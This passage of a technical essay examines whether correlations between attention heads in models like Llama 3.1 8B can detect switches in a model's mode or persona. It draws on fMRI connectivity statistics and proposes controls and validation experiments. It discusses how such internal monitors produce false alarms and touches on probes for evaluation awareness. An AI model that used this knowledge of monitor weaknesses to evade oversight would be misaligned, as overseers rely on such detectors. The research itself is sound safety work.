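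Ugail and Howard compared five conditions: reasoning, repeating a phrase, very random sampling, and reasoning after each of two kinds of damage to the model. For each of the 15 runs per condition, they calculated the standard deviation of synchrony over time and combined it with a measure of how long fluctuations in activity persist. They report that the combined score was significantly higher for reasoning than for random sampling, but not significantly higher than for repetition. These statistics are doubtful because their F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, is 3.75, while the averages and standard errors they give imply about 23.

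The experiment also compared separate runs, so no run contained a switch. The standard deviation of synchrony barely differed between conditions, ranging from 0.039 to 0.041. If the 128 phases were unrelated, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √[(1 − π/4)/128], which is also 0.041.

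## False changes in connectivity found in brain imaging

Windowed correlations fluctuate even when the true relationship between two units stays the same. The synchrony that Ugail and Howard measured in GPT-2 varied about as much as it would by chance, and chance may also explain much of the changing connectivity reported in brain imaging. Brain researchers have argued about this for more than a decade and have developed several ways to tell false changes from real ones.

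*Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?* (Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues, 2016) compares estimating connectivity in sliding windows to measuring the speed of an approaching car with a laser gun. The gun is imperfect, so its readings vary even if the car's speed is constant. Similarly, the correlation in one window is only an estimate of the true correlation, so it varies from window to window even if the true correlation is constant.

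### Sampling error

The Fisher transformation makes the size of this error easy to calculate. For n independent, normally distributed readings, the standard error of a transformed correlation is:

1/√(n − 3)

This gives the Fisher-transformed correlation a standard error of 0.128 for 64 readings and 0.063 for 256. The untransformed correlation has almost the same error when the true correlation is near zero, but about 0.36 times the transformed correlation's error when the true correlation is 0.8.

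Even small errors matter when a detector tracks many pairs. If all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B varied independently, about 1,400 of the 523,776 pairs would still have correlations more than three standard errors from zero in any given window. An alarm based on the few most extreme pairs would therefore go off in every window.

Brain scans are autocorrelated, like activity in language models, so their readings are not independent. The number of independent readings that a window is worth is its effective sample size. A formula that the statistician Maurice Bartlett published in 1935 estimates it for two unrelated series:

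effective n = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Here a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations, the correlation of each series with itself one reading later. The formula assumes that this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further reading. The table shows the effect on a window of 256 readings when both series have the same autocorrelation.

| Lag-one autocorrelation | Effective sample size | Standard error |
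|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.31 |

At 0.9, two unrelated series would have a correlation above 0.38 or below −0.38 in about one window out of 20. Because the formula multiplies a by b, the effective sample size shrinks only if both series are autocorrelated.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. Two separate brains at rest should have no real connectivity, so a test with a 5% error rate should have found about six significant correlations. A test that ignored autocorrelation found 40, and their corrected test found three. Some regions had strong autocorrelation and others almost none, so a single correction for the whole brain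 would be wrong for many pairs of regions.

The effective sample size can also change during a recording. Patel and Bullmore (2016), in *A wavelet-based estimator of the degrees of freedom*, remove bursts of noise caused by head movement, which leaves less usable data in some parts of a scan. They then lengthen each window until it contains a set amount of usable data. Otherwise, connectivity could seem to change only because some windows were noisier than others.

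### Windows shorter than the slowest fluctuation

False changes can appear without any randomness. *On spurious and real fluctuations of dynamic functional connectivity during rest* (Leonardi and Van De Ville, 2014) shows this with two waves of the same frequency whose relationship never changes. For example, if each wave takes 40 seconds to complete a cycle and the second lags the first by 5 seconds, their correlation over a long recording is 0.71. But the correlation measured in a 20-second window ranges from 0.05 to 0.94, depending on where the window falls. It is high when both waves rise or fall together through most of the window, and low when one wave has already passed its peak while the other is still climbing.

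A 40-second window always contains one full cycle, so it gives 0.71 wherever we place it. Leonardi and Van De Ville therefore propose that a window should last at least as long as one cycle of the slowest fluctuation in the signals:

w ≥ 1/f_min

In this formula, w is the length of the window and f_min is the lowest frequency. Brain researchers often study fluctuations as slow as 0.01 cycles per second, which would require windows of at least 100 seconds.

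Researchers can use shorter windows if they first filter out the slower fluctuations. But a 20-second window would require removing everything below 0.05 cycles per second, which includes much of the activity they want to study. The window would also contain only 10 images if the scanner took one every 2 seconds, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to differ significantly from zero.

Filtering out slow activity does not always remove slow changes in connectivity. Suppose one unit's activity is a fast wave, and another's is the same wave multiplied by a very slow one. The correlation between them moves gradually back and forth between 1 and −1. Neither unit's activity contains the slow frequency, so the filter would leave the change in connectivity intact.

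### Testing against artificial data

To check whether correlations fluctuate more than they would by chance, researchers compare the real recording with surrogate data in which connectivity does not change. Hindriks and colleagues recommend the following test:

1. Compute the windowed correlations and summarize how much they fluctuate in one number, such as their standard deviation.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split each signal into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude (its height) and a starting phase.
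3. Draw a random phase shift for each frequency, and apply the same shift to every signal's wave at that frequency.
4. Add the waves back together to make a set of artificial signals, and compute the same summary number for them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 hundreds or thousands of times. If the real number is larger than 95% of the artificial ones, reject the hypothesis that nothing changed.

The waves keep their amplitudes, so each artificial signal has the same autocorrelation as the original. All the signals receive the same shifts, so their relative timing at each frequency and their correlation over the whole recording also stay the same. However, the shifts scramble the timing between waves of different frequencies, so if two signals were strongly correlated only in the second half of the real recording, the artificial signals would not reproduce that pattern.

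Li and colleagues make surrogates for attention heads by shifting each signal separately, which tests only whether connectivity exists. Some brain researchers have mistakenly used separate shifts to test whether connectivity changes. Correlations fluctuate more by chance when the true correlation is zero than when it is strong. For a strongly connected pair, the correlation between the shifted signals would therefore fluctuate too much, and the test could miss a real change.

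Hindriks and colleagues demonstrate the correct test on two simulated signals with a constant true correlation. The correlation measured in 60-second windows varied between negative and positive values, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The test correctly found no evidence of change, because 0.24 was within the range of standard deviations for the artificial signals. From a graph of the measured correlations alone, someone could easily have thought that the two signals moved in and out of synchrony.

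### Why the test misses real changes

A short recording may not contain enough data to reveal a change that did happen. Suppose we divide a recording into separate windows of K independent readings, and the true correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of η (the Greek letter eta). Hindriks and colleagues show that the variance of the measured correlations is then approximately:

1/K + η²

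The first term is sampling error and the second is real change. With one image every 2 seconds, a one-minute window contains 30 images, so sampling error contributes about 0.033. If η is 0.2, real change adds 0.04. This more than doubles the variance, but a 10-minute scan provides only ten separate windows for estimating that variance.

They then simulated changes of this strength that took place over about three minutes. The test detected them in about 15% of 5-minute scans and about 50% of 50-minute scans. The best window was roughly a third as long as the timescale of the changes, which researchers do not know in advance.

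Real scans gave similar results. Hindriks and colleagues analyzed 75 scans of three anesthetized monkeys and 48 scans of 24 people. No pair of brain regions showed a statistically significant change in any single scan. After averaging each region's results over all its connections and sessions, however, they found significant changes in 213 of 436 regions in one monkey and in all 66 regions in people.

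These results suggest that brain connectivity does change, but that a single scan rarely contains enough data to show it. A detector of mode switches would have to work from one conversation at a time. It could average over many pairs of units within that conversation, but not over additional conversations.

### What a positive result means

As Hindriks and colleagues point out, the artificial signals are stationary in every respect, so any change in the recording can lead the test to reject the hypothesis that nothing changed, even if the coupling between two regions stayed the same. For example, suppose two regions share a signal with a variance of 1, and each also has its own noise with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8. If the noise in each region rises to a variance of 1 halfway through the scan, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the shared signal is as strong as before.

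A stationary recording can also fail the test. The artificial signals are sums of many waves with random phases, so their values are close to normally distributed. If the real activity contains occasional large bursts, it may differ from the artificial signals because of the bursts alone.

*Dynamic functional connectivity as a neural correlate of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* (Tijhuis, Broeders and colleagues, 2021) shows how easy it is to read too much into a positive result. The researchers scanned 35 patients and 19 healthy people, then made 100 artificial copies of each person's recording that kept the original correlations. On average, connectivity fluctuated more in the real recordings than in the copies, and the researchers concluded that "nonspurious" dynamic connectivity was present.

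They used 59-second windows but kept fluctuations with cycles of up to 100 seconds, which breaks Leonardi and Van De Ville's rule. But the artificial recordings contained the same slow fluctuations, so this does not explain the difference. A more serious problem is that the participants lay with their eyes closed for more than seven minutes. Some may have become drowsy, and drowsiness changes connectivity. In a study of fatigue, drowsiness could also differ between patients and healthy people.

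A negative result is easy to misread too, because a stationary system can still be changing. Laumann and colleagues give the example of a frictionless pendulum, which keeps moving although the pattern of its motion never changes. A system that switches at random between two patterns of connectivity is also stationary in the long run if the odds of switching stay the same. Liegeois, Yeo and Van De Ville argue in *Interpreting null models of resting-state functional MRI dynamics* that tests against artificial data help to characterize a recording, but that passing one should not be a "mandatory validation step" for a measure of brain dynamics.

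Their point matters for detecting mode switches. An operator wants to know which mode a model is in now, and a connectivity measure could help even if the model's behavior were stationary over many conversations. But the operator would still need evidence that the measure distinguishes the modes better than chance, which a graph of fluctuating correlations does not provide.

### How reliable the published findings are

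Laumann and colleagues believe that sampling error explains most of the apparent changes in connectivity during rest. To measure this error, they ran 1,000 simulations of pairs of realistic brain signals with fixed correlations. With less than two minutes of data, the ranges containing 95% of the estimates overlapped even for true correlations of 0.1 and 0.7. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes of data. Researchers typically estimate connectivity over windows of 30 to 120 seconds.

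Measuring how much connectivity varies is harder than measuring connectivity itself. Correlation is a second-order statistic, but the variance of correlations is fourth-order because it involves squaring them, and higher-order statistics need more data for the same precision. Even a reliable estimate of one person's static connectivity takes about 30 to 100 minutes of scanning or more. In the 204 papers that Laumann and colleagues surveyed, the median scan time was 8 minutes per person.

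When researchers scan the same people several times, measures of changing connectivity usually have an intraclass correlation below 0.5, meaning that lasting differences between people account for less than half of the variation. Some of the remaining variation could be real, because a person's connectivity may change in different ways on different days. Reliability also depends on how researchers summarize the fluctuations. *Test-retest reliability of dynamic functional connectivity in resting state fMRI* compares three summaries in 820 people with four scans each, and finds the highest reliability for a measure of how far and for how long correlations stray from their median.

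Laumann and colleagues also describe an experiment that compared causes of variation in connectivity. Nine people performed five tasks on each of ten days. The table shows roughly how much of the total variation each cause explained.

| Cause | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 50% or more |
| Effects of tasks that differed from person to person | 10% |
| Effects of tasks that were common to everyone | 5% |
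| Differences between days | 5% |

Laumann and colleagues reason that a passing thought is unlikely to change a resting person's connectivity more than switching to a new task does. If so, the changes many researchers are looking for would be small and brief, and therefore very hard to measure in short windows.

The shares look less discouraging if we compare each person only with themselves, because this removes the stable differences between people. Task effects then make up about 15 of the remaining 50 or fewer percentage points, which is at least 30%. A detector could benefit in a similar way from comparing a model's activity with a baseline from the same model, although we can't infer the size of a mode switch's effect from the brain figures.

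### Head motion, breathing and sleep

More data reduces sampling error, but it does not remove false changes caused by head movement or breathing. Head movements of about a tenth of a millimeter can distort measured connectivity. Breathing affects the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which alters the scanner's signal across much of the brain. If a person moves or breathes differently for part of a scan, connectivity can appear to change even though the interaction between brain regions has not.

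These problems are especially serious in comparisons between groups. Children move more than adults, and people with psychiatric conditions often move more than healthy volunteers. Laumann and colleagues found that 81% of the papers they surveyed studied clinical populations, but only 32% discarded images taken during small movements. Only 24% used movement as a covariate to adjust the statistical comparison for how much each person moved.

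Researchers disagree about how much head motion affects measures of changing connectivity. According to *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, some studies found that motion biases these measures and that current cleaning methods may not fully correct the bias, while others found only a small effect. The evidence that motion biases static connectivity is much stronger.

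Arousal (how alert a person is) causes a different problem because its effects on the brain are real. Falling asleep changes connectivity enough for a program to identify stages of sleep from brain scans. When researchers applied such a program to scans of people who were supposed to be resting awake with their eyes closed, it classified a third of them as having entered light sleep within three minutes. In Laumann and colleagues' survey, 46% of the papers used scans with eyes closed and only 8% monitored arousal.

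If a person becomes drowsy during a scan, a test against artificial data could correctly detect a change in connectivity, but a researcher could still be wrong to attribute the change to a new thought or a disease. Arousal also affects breathing, heart rate and movement, so the direct effects of drowsiness on connectivity are hard to separate from those of breathing more slowly or moving less.

### The case for real changes

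The most direct evidence that connectivity changes comes from experiments in which people perform different tasks. Programs trained on labeled examples can identify a person's task from connectivity, and Leonardi and Van De Ville cite studies that support using windows of 30 to 60 seconds to distinguish mental states. Short windows therefore contain some usable information despite their sampling error.

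However, the researchers in these experiments know when the tasks change and can train a program on many examples of each task. They also have to remove the direct response to the task from the data, because two regions that both react whenever a picture appears will have correlated activity even if they do not interact. Success with imposed tasks does not show that fluctuations in a resting person's connectivity reflect changes of thought.

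Evidence about spontaneous thought is weaker. Researchers have predicted some features of people's thoughts from scans, such as how self-focused the thoughts were, but they used levels of brain activity, not connectivity. In studies that did link connectivity to what people reported thinking about, the strongest relationship was only 0.28. Those studies compared different people, so the link could reflect lasting differences between people in how they think rather than changes during the scan.

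Electrical recordings made during a scan provide an independent check on whether fluctuations in connectivity are only measurement noise. In one study that Hindriks and colleagues discuss, windowed connectivity varied with the strength of brain waves measured from the scalp. Damaraju also found that certain connectivity states coincided with distinct electrical patterns. Random scanner errors would not vary with an electrical recording, so these findings count against the fluctuations being only noise.

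A link between an electrical recording and fluctuations in measured correlation is stronger evidence that the fluctuations reflect brain activity than that the true correlation changed. Two regions with a constant true correlation will, by chance, be more closely synchronized in some windows than in others, and an electrical recording may pick up the same chance events. Arousal can also affect both measurements. Hindriks and colleagues therefore consider such links informative about the brain but not proof of dynamic connectivity.

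In the monkeys that Hindriks and colleagues studied, electrodes had recorded brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. After these bursts, activity rose in many parts of the cortex and fell in many deeper regions. Almost all the regions in and around the hippocampus showed changing connectivity, and the researchers suggest that the bursts may have contributed to this. If so, the change was real, but measuring activity might have revealed it more directly than measuring correlation.

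Simulations also support using windows, within limits. Liuzzi and colleagues found that measured connectivity varied more when the true connectivity changed than when it stayed constant with added noise. A higher signal-to-noise ratio improved tracking of these changes only moderately, so researchers would still need suitable windows with better recordings.

Hidden Markov models avoid some of the problems with windows because they pool data from every moment assigned to a state. Laumann and colleagues regard them as a promising alternative, but only 2.4% of the papers in their survey used them. Researchers using these models still need to compare their results with stationary data, and they can mistake drowsiness or head motion for a new state of mind as easily as they can with windows.

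Many researchers still use windows and try to limit the errors. *Normative brain-state trajectories reveal deviation from healthy aging in AD*, a 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, used 120-second windows to balance precision against detail over time. *Differentiating language-specific from language-related network dynamics using dynamic functional connectivity analysis*, a study from the same year on how the brain processes language, used 30-second windows. To reduce error, it measured connectivity between fairly large brain regions and drew conclusions only about groups of people. It states that these conclusions do not depend on how stable the measurements are for any one person.

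## What else changes connectivity in a language model, and how to control for it

Several causes of false findings in brain imaging, such as head movement and signal delays from blood flow, do not exist in language models. Researchers can also record every unit in a model exactly and run the same text through it again, whereas a person cannot repeat a train of thought exactly.

The second run will be nearly identical to the first if researchers feed in the recorded tokens instead of having the model generate new ones. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their settings, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much this affects probes that classify a model's internal activity. When both runs used identical text, 0.076% of the classifications changed. When rounding had led the model to generate different tokens, 12.9% changed. With 32-bit arithmetic, which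 is more precise, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

The remaining sources of false changes are the text and the design of the transformer. A conversation's turns, formatting and topics can all alter the correlations between units while the model stays in the same mode.

### When a shift in the mean looks like connectivity

Suppose heads A and B vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean activity of each rises by 2 at the switch. Their true correlation is 0 in both modes. But a window that straddles the switch contains lower readings of both heads from before it and higher readings of both from after it, so the heads appear correlated.

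The formula for windows that mix the user's text with the model's also applies to windows that span a mode switch. If half the tokens come from the new mode, p(1 − p)d² is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The table shows the correlation as the window moves past the switch.

| Share of the window after the switch | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
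| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0 |

The correlation of 0.5 is not present in either mode. It disappears once the window has passed the switch, whereas a real change in connectivity would last as long as the new mode. A correlation that rises and falls over exactly one window length may therefore be an artifact of the window spanning the switch.

An alarm here would be correct, because the mode did change, but the detector would have found a change in the mean, which a simpler detector could have found sooner. With a window of 256 tokens and a cutoff of three times the typical chance error, the correlation crosses its cutoff about 16 tokens after the switch. The mean of head A would take 24 tokens with the same window, but a mean doesn't need such a long window. With a window of 16 tokens, it crosses its cutoff after 6. A correlation over 16 tokens would never reach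 its cutoff, which would be about 0.75. Shorter windows give more chances for false alarms, but raising the cutoff for the mean to four times the chance error would delay the alarm by only two tokens.

The change-point test G has the same weakness. With 20 tokens on each side of this switch, the covariance matrix for the whole stretch has a determinant of 3, and the matrix for each part has a determinant of 1. G is then 40 × ln 3, or about 44, more than three times the 13.5 that came from a real change in correlation. Subtracting each part's mean before computing all three matrices brings G back to about zero.

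When a sliding window is used, the switch point is unknown, so the data can't be divided there. One solution is to correlate the token-to-token changes in activity instead of the activity itself. The shift in the mean then affects only one of these changes, and the false correlation in a 256-token window falls below 0.01. However, this also removes most of the slow fluctuations that heads might share in a lasting mode, and the window then contains about as much information as 171 independent readings.

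Shifts in mean activation are probably common in ordinary text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that distant tokens are similar partly because each text has its own average activation, and that this effect grows in deeper layers. A change of subject in a conversation may therefore shift the means of many units at once, especially in deep layers, and create false correlations among them.

### Shared input from the residual stream

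All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and Li and colleagues call this common input "the dominant artifact" in their measurements. If its effect were constant, it would make heads correlated without changing their correlation over time. But the correlation changes when the input starts to vary more or less than before. Suppose each head's activity is a shared signal plus its own noise, which has a variance of 1. If the variance of the shared signal rises from 0.25 to 1, the correlation between two heads rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though both respond to their input as they did before.

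Li and colleagues correct for this with the length of the stream vector, but length is a poor summary of what heads receive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain that models such as Llama rescale the vector to a fixed length before each block reads it, so the heads receive its direction but not its original length. The direction also carries most of the meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes to recognize properties such as sentiment. On one set of movie reviews, a probe given only the direction of Llama 3.1 8B's activations was right 92.4% of the time, while one given only their length was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

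A stronger correction would predict each head's activity from the top 20 principal components of the rescaled stream at the layer where the head reads, then correlate what remains. Researchers should estimate the prediction formula once, on ordinary text, and keep it fixed, because if they re-estimated it in every window, a change in the formula could look like a change in connectivity.

Subtracting the residual stream's influence might also remove evidence of the mode switch. The Assistant Axis is a direction in the residual stream, so if a change of persona affects the heads through that direction, the correction would remove its effect. It would be best to compute connectivity both with and without the correction. If only the uncorrected connectivity changes, the heads' shared input has changed, and it would be simpler to monitor the stream directly.

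Correcting for a shared signal can also introduce negative correlations. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by setting negative correlations to zero before sorting heads into communities. A detector that did the same would miss any heads that began to take turns being active.

### Position in the context

Activations change as a text gets longer, even in ordinary writing. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each position, they collected the activation vectors from many texts, rescaled them to length 1, and computed the dot product s for every pair of texts. They then estimated the number of dimensions in use as:

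D = 1 / (average of s²)

D is 1 if all the vectors lie along a single line, and k if they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. In both models, D rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the tokens' activations within each text, so the rise depends on the order of the activations. The similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart also varied with position.

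Lubana and colleagues also found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Chance would explain some of this, since 500 random directions would capture about 12% of the variance in a vector with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, most of what a model represents at a given token seems to carry over from the recent context.

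These measurements compare different texts at the same position, so they don't measure how much the correlations between heads change within one conversation. But they make it risky to assume that windows at token 200 and token 8,000 should have the same correlations if the mode is the same. A detector that used the start of each conversation as its baseline might report a mode switch just because the conversation had become long.

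Researchers can control for this by collecting a baseline set of ordinary conversations without mode switches and recording the mean and standard deviation of every correlation at each position. The detector would then report how many standard deviations a new correlation lies from the mean for its position. The baseline conversations need to be as long as the ones the detector will monitor, because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and on conversations with many turns.

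### Attention sinks and massive activations

The weights that a head assigns to earlier tokens always add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the attention then collects on a token with little content, usually the first. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Attention sinks often also have massive activations, meaning that a few entries of the residual stream have values far outside their normal range, often by several orders of magnitude.

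According to Sun and colleagues, these values arise because a block of artificial neurons in an early layer strongly amplifies one direction. When a token's vector points that way, all the affected entries jump together, in almost fixed proportions, and stay high until blocks near the end of the model cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear in the 7th layer and disappear in the last two.

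A single token at which two entries both take extreme values is close to the worst case for a correlation. Suppose two entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, but both reach 100 at one token. Their correlation is 0.97 in any 256-token window that contains that token, and drops to about 0 when the token leaves the window. Even if both entries reached only 10, the correlation with the token in the window would be 0.28.

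Networks built from entries of the residual stream, like those of Zheng and colleagues, are the most exposed to this problem. Attention heads are partly protected because they read a rescaled stream. However, many heads may attend to the same sink at the same points in the text, which could also make their activity vary together.

The simplest control is to keep the sink tokens in the context but leave them out of the correlations. Researchers have to locate these tokens separately in each model, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the sink is not always the first token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also found sinks at punctuation marks, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of." It studied hybrid models, which replace some of the standard attention with a kind that needs less computation. Large activations were a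 less reliable sign of a sink in these models, so the researchers located sinks from the attention itself.

Rank correlation is a useful second safeguard. It replaces each reading with its rank within the window, so a highest reading of 100 counts the same as a highest reading of any other size. The spike that produced a correlation of 0.97 would then add only about 0.01 to the correlation.

Using only the tokens that the model generated also helps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of activation lengths was 140% of the mean across all the tokens of a prompt, but only 12.5% across generated tokens. The difference was much smaller (126% and 90%) in the base version, which has not been trained as an assistant.

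### Turn boundaries and chat templates

Chat software inserts special tokens between messages to show who is speaking. In Gemma, five tokens separate the user's turn from the model's: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the model's turn, the word "model" and another line break. *Many Are My Names* (2026) treats these five tokens as a separate group. Models can respond to such tokens very differently from ordinary words. *Breaking the Block* (2025) measured features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where a feature is a pattern extracted from the model's activations. With one version of its method, the strongest feature on the marker that opens a message header had an average value of 7.1, compared with 0.8 for the strongest feature on the word "user".

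The tokens between turns can make connectivity depend on message length. Suppose two heads are otherwise independent, but both are 3 standard deviations more active on these tokens. If these tokens make up 10% of the window, the correlation is 0.45. If the messages become about ten times longer, the share falls to 1% and the correlation drops to 0.08. A user who started writing longer messages could cause this without any change in the model. Longer replies could also be a sign of a new mode, but counting the tokens in each reply would detect that with much less work.

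The detector should therefore leave these tokens out of the main calculation. It could still examine them separately, because they may contain information about the upcoming reply. *Many Are My Names* cites earlier work in which activity at the last line break before a reply predicted the emotion the model would express. However, each turn provides only one such reading.

Connectivity also depends on who is speaking. Lubana and colleagues separated Gemma's activity into a slow part, predictable from the context, and a fast part that is new at each token. In 1,000 conversations, the slow part differed clearly between the user's tokens and the model's. This supports subtracting a separate mean for each speaker, or using only the model's tokens.

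### Topic, format and repetition

Connectivity reflects more than the broad subject of a text, such as physics or law. Zheng and colleagues used correlations to predict the year of a historical artwork (R² up to 0.55) and the coordinates of a place (R² up to 0.71). A new scene in a story might also change connectivity. Lubana and colleagues found that, in 50 short stories, the slowly changing part of the activity was much more similar between tokens from the same event than from different events.

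Changes of format and language can also confound connectivity measurements. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths at the last token of each prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct varied by about 6% among code samples and 13% among news articles, so moving from prose to code could change how much a shared signal varies. A change of language can alter how many tokens a sentence takes, so a window with the same number of tokens covers more or less of the conversation.

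*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that researchers can easily mistake a model's sensitivity to format for awareness of being tested. Earlier studies had trained probes to detect whether a model was taking a test or helping an ordinary user. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using exam questions and real user requests of similar length. When another model rewrote the user requests in the format of exam questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When the requests were made more formal but did not look like exam questions, it classified almost none of them as tests.

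Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and its error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. Training on every combination is a good way to separate mode from content, but the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognize the datasets.

Repetition reduces the amount of independent data. An agent that keeps running the same command may read the same 20 tokens of output each time. If the heads respond roughly the same way each time, a window of 256 tokens contains only about 20 independent readings. The typical chance error is then 0.22 instead of 0.06, so a correlation of 0.4 between two unrelated heads would not be surprising. This correlation would last as long as the repetition, so it could look like a stable new mode.

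Having the model read the same repeated text as a quotation in an otherwise ordinary conversation is a better control for repetition than discarding the text. If connectivity changes just as much there, the repetition is enough to explain the change. Discarding repeated text would be a mistake because repetition can itself be a symptom of a switch, as in the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended in exchanges of symbols.

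### Why phase-randomized data suit conversations poorly

The test that brain researchers run with phase-shifted artificial data works badly for text, because activity jumps at turn boundaries and spikes at certain tokens. A jump or spike consists of many waves that line up at one moment, and shifting their phases spreads it over the whole recording.

For example, suppose two heads are independent in a 10,000-token conversation, except that both spike to 100 standard deviations at one token in the middle. With 256-token windows that move 64 tokens at a time, 4 of the 153 windows contain the spike and have a correlation of 0.97. The rest have correlations near 0, and the standard deviation across all the windows is about 0.17. In the artificial data, the spike's energy is spread across all the tokens as shared noise, so every window has a correlation of about 0.5, with a standard deviation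 of 0.05. The test would therefore indicate that connectivity changed, although the only unusual event was a single token.

Removing the spikes would not be enough, because the jumps between the user's turns and the model's would remain. Shuffling individual tokens doesn't work either, since it removes the similarity between neighboring tokens and so makes chance fluctuations look smaller than they are.

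Shuffling whole replies preserves the structure within each reply. Researchers would compute one correlation matrix from the replies before a suspected switch and another from the replies after it, then measure the distance between the two matrices. They would repeat the measurement many times with the same replies divided into two groups at random. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, chance differences between replies are unlikely to explain it.

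This test needs a reasonably long conversation. Six replies can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 10%. With twenty replies, there are 92,378 ways to make two groups of ten. The test would also respond to gradual changes with position, so researchers should first subtract the baseline for each position.

### A test that separates mode from content

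No single control deals with all of these artifacts, but one experiment could combine several controls. Researchers would create four versions of a 20-reply conversation on each of a few hundred topics. At a randomly chosen reply, every version would receive a new instruction. In two versions, the instruction would change the model's mode, for example by giving it a new goal. In the other two, the instruction would be a trivial request of the same length, such as to write dates in a different format. One version of each kind would also change the topic at that reply.

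| Instruction | Topic stays the same | Topic changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial request | No alarm | No alarm |
| New mode | Alarm | Alarm |

The table shows how a good detector should respond. A detector that responded to content would raise alarms in the right-hand column, whatever the instruction. The instruction arrives at a different point each time, so a detector also could not succeed by learning that switches happen after a certain number of tokens.

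Researchers would still need to confirm each mode switch with the repeated-question test. Conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction, as happened with Qwen3-235B in the trading task, would serve as extra controls.

A model in a new mode also writes different words, and these could change connectivity by themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers can feed the replies written in each mode back through the model after each of the two instructions. If connectivity depended only on which replies the model was reading, the detector would be responding to content. If the same replies produced different connectivity after different instructions, their wording could not explain the difference. The comparison is clearest soon after the instruction, because a long passage written in either mode might shift the model into that mode regardless of the instruction.

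Another check is to run the transcripts through a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has no persona or goal, so any switches the detector finds in it must come from the text or the architecture. Finding no switches would be less informative, because an untrained model may smooth out changes in the text that would affect a trained one. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that an untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly over the context, which could have this effect.

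The researchers should choose the heads, window length and cutoff using half of the topics, then test the detector on the other half and on at least one kind of switch not used in making those choices. All four versions of a conversation need to stay in the same half. Dividing the data by window would be a serious error, because neighboring windows overlap.

Finally, researchers should compare three detectors at the same false-alarm rate. The first would use only the mean activity of each head, the second would add the variances, and the third would also add the correlations. Each should use the window length that suits it best, since a mean can be estimated from a much shorter window than a correlation. The case for connectivity would depend on how much the third detector outperforms the second.

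That improvement might be small. If adding correlations let the detector catch another 15% of all switches but made it miss 5% that the simpler detector caught, researchers would need about 155 independent conversations with switches for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If correlations added nothing, an operator could monitor 1,024 means and 1,024 variances instead of about half a million correlations.

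## Other internal detectors: activation directions and latent-state models

Besides using means and variances as alternatives to connectivity, researchers have projected a model's activity onto fixed directions, inferred hidden states from how the activity changes, and combined several measures of its rhythm into one score. All these methods can use the same recordings, so researchers can compare them with connectivity on the same conversations.

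### Reading a fixed direction

To read a direction, a monitor takes the residual stream vector h(t) at one layer, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of a fixed vector v, and adds up the products:

s(t) = h(t) · v

In Llama 3.1 8B, a projection takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while running the model takes about 8 billion. Multiplying the activities of every pair of heads would take 128 times as many as the projection, still very few compared with running the model. The more important advantage of a projection is that it gives a reading at every token, whereas a correlation needs a window of dozens or hundreds of tokens.

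In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found such directions in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To get a direction from sad to happy, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once with instructions to be sad and once to be happy. They subtracted the average activity in the sad answers from the average in the happy ones, then gave less weight to entries that varied a lot within each set. They found directions for interest, focus and impulsivity in the same way, and tracked all four over 100 ten-turn conversations per model.

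The directions still worked in the middle of a conversation. The researchers had each model rewrite some replies to sound as happy or as sad as possible, then removed the instruction before measuring the activity. They did the same for the other three directions. The scores differed in the expected way in all 32 combinations of model and direction, and the difference was significant in 31. But the rewritten replies contained happier or sadder words, so the scores may partly reflect the text.

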